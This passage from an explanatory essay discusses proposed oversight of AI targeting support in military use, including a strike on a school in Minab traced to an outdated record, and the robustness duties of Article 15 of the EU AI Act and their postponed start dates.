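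Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support as well. They would require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and lawyers to review the systems themselves. They also recommend funding research on security and reliability, setting standards for purchases and training the people who use the systems.

These proposals are untested. Records of a system's reasoning could help reviewers find an invented or unsupported claim. They would have helped less with the school in Minab, where the software could have reasoned correctly from an outdated record. A requirement to confirm old records before a strike would address that error more directly. Careful review at every stage would take time that commanders may not have when a target is about to move.

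Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist errors, faults and attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system more robust. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

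The Act would cover few of the systems discussed so far. It excludes military uses, leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle rules and does not list share trading as high-risk. It could apply to software that keeps an electricity grid safe. Even there, technical standards and the regulators who enforce them will largely determine what counts as "appropriate". The duties have not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence of how well they work.
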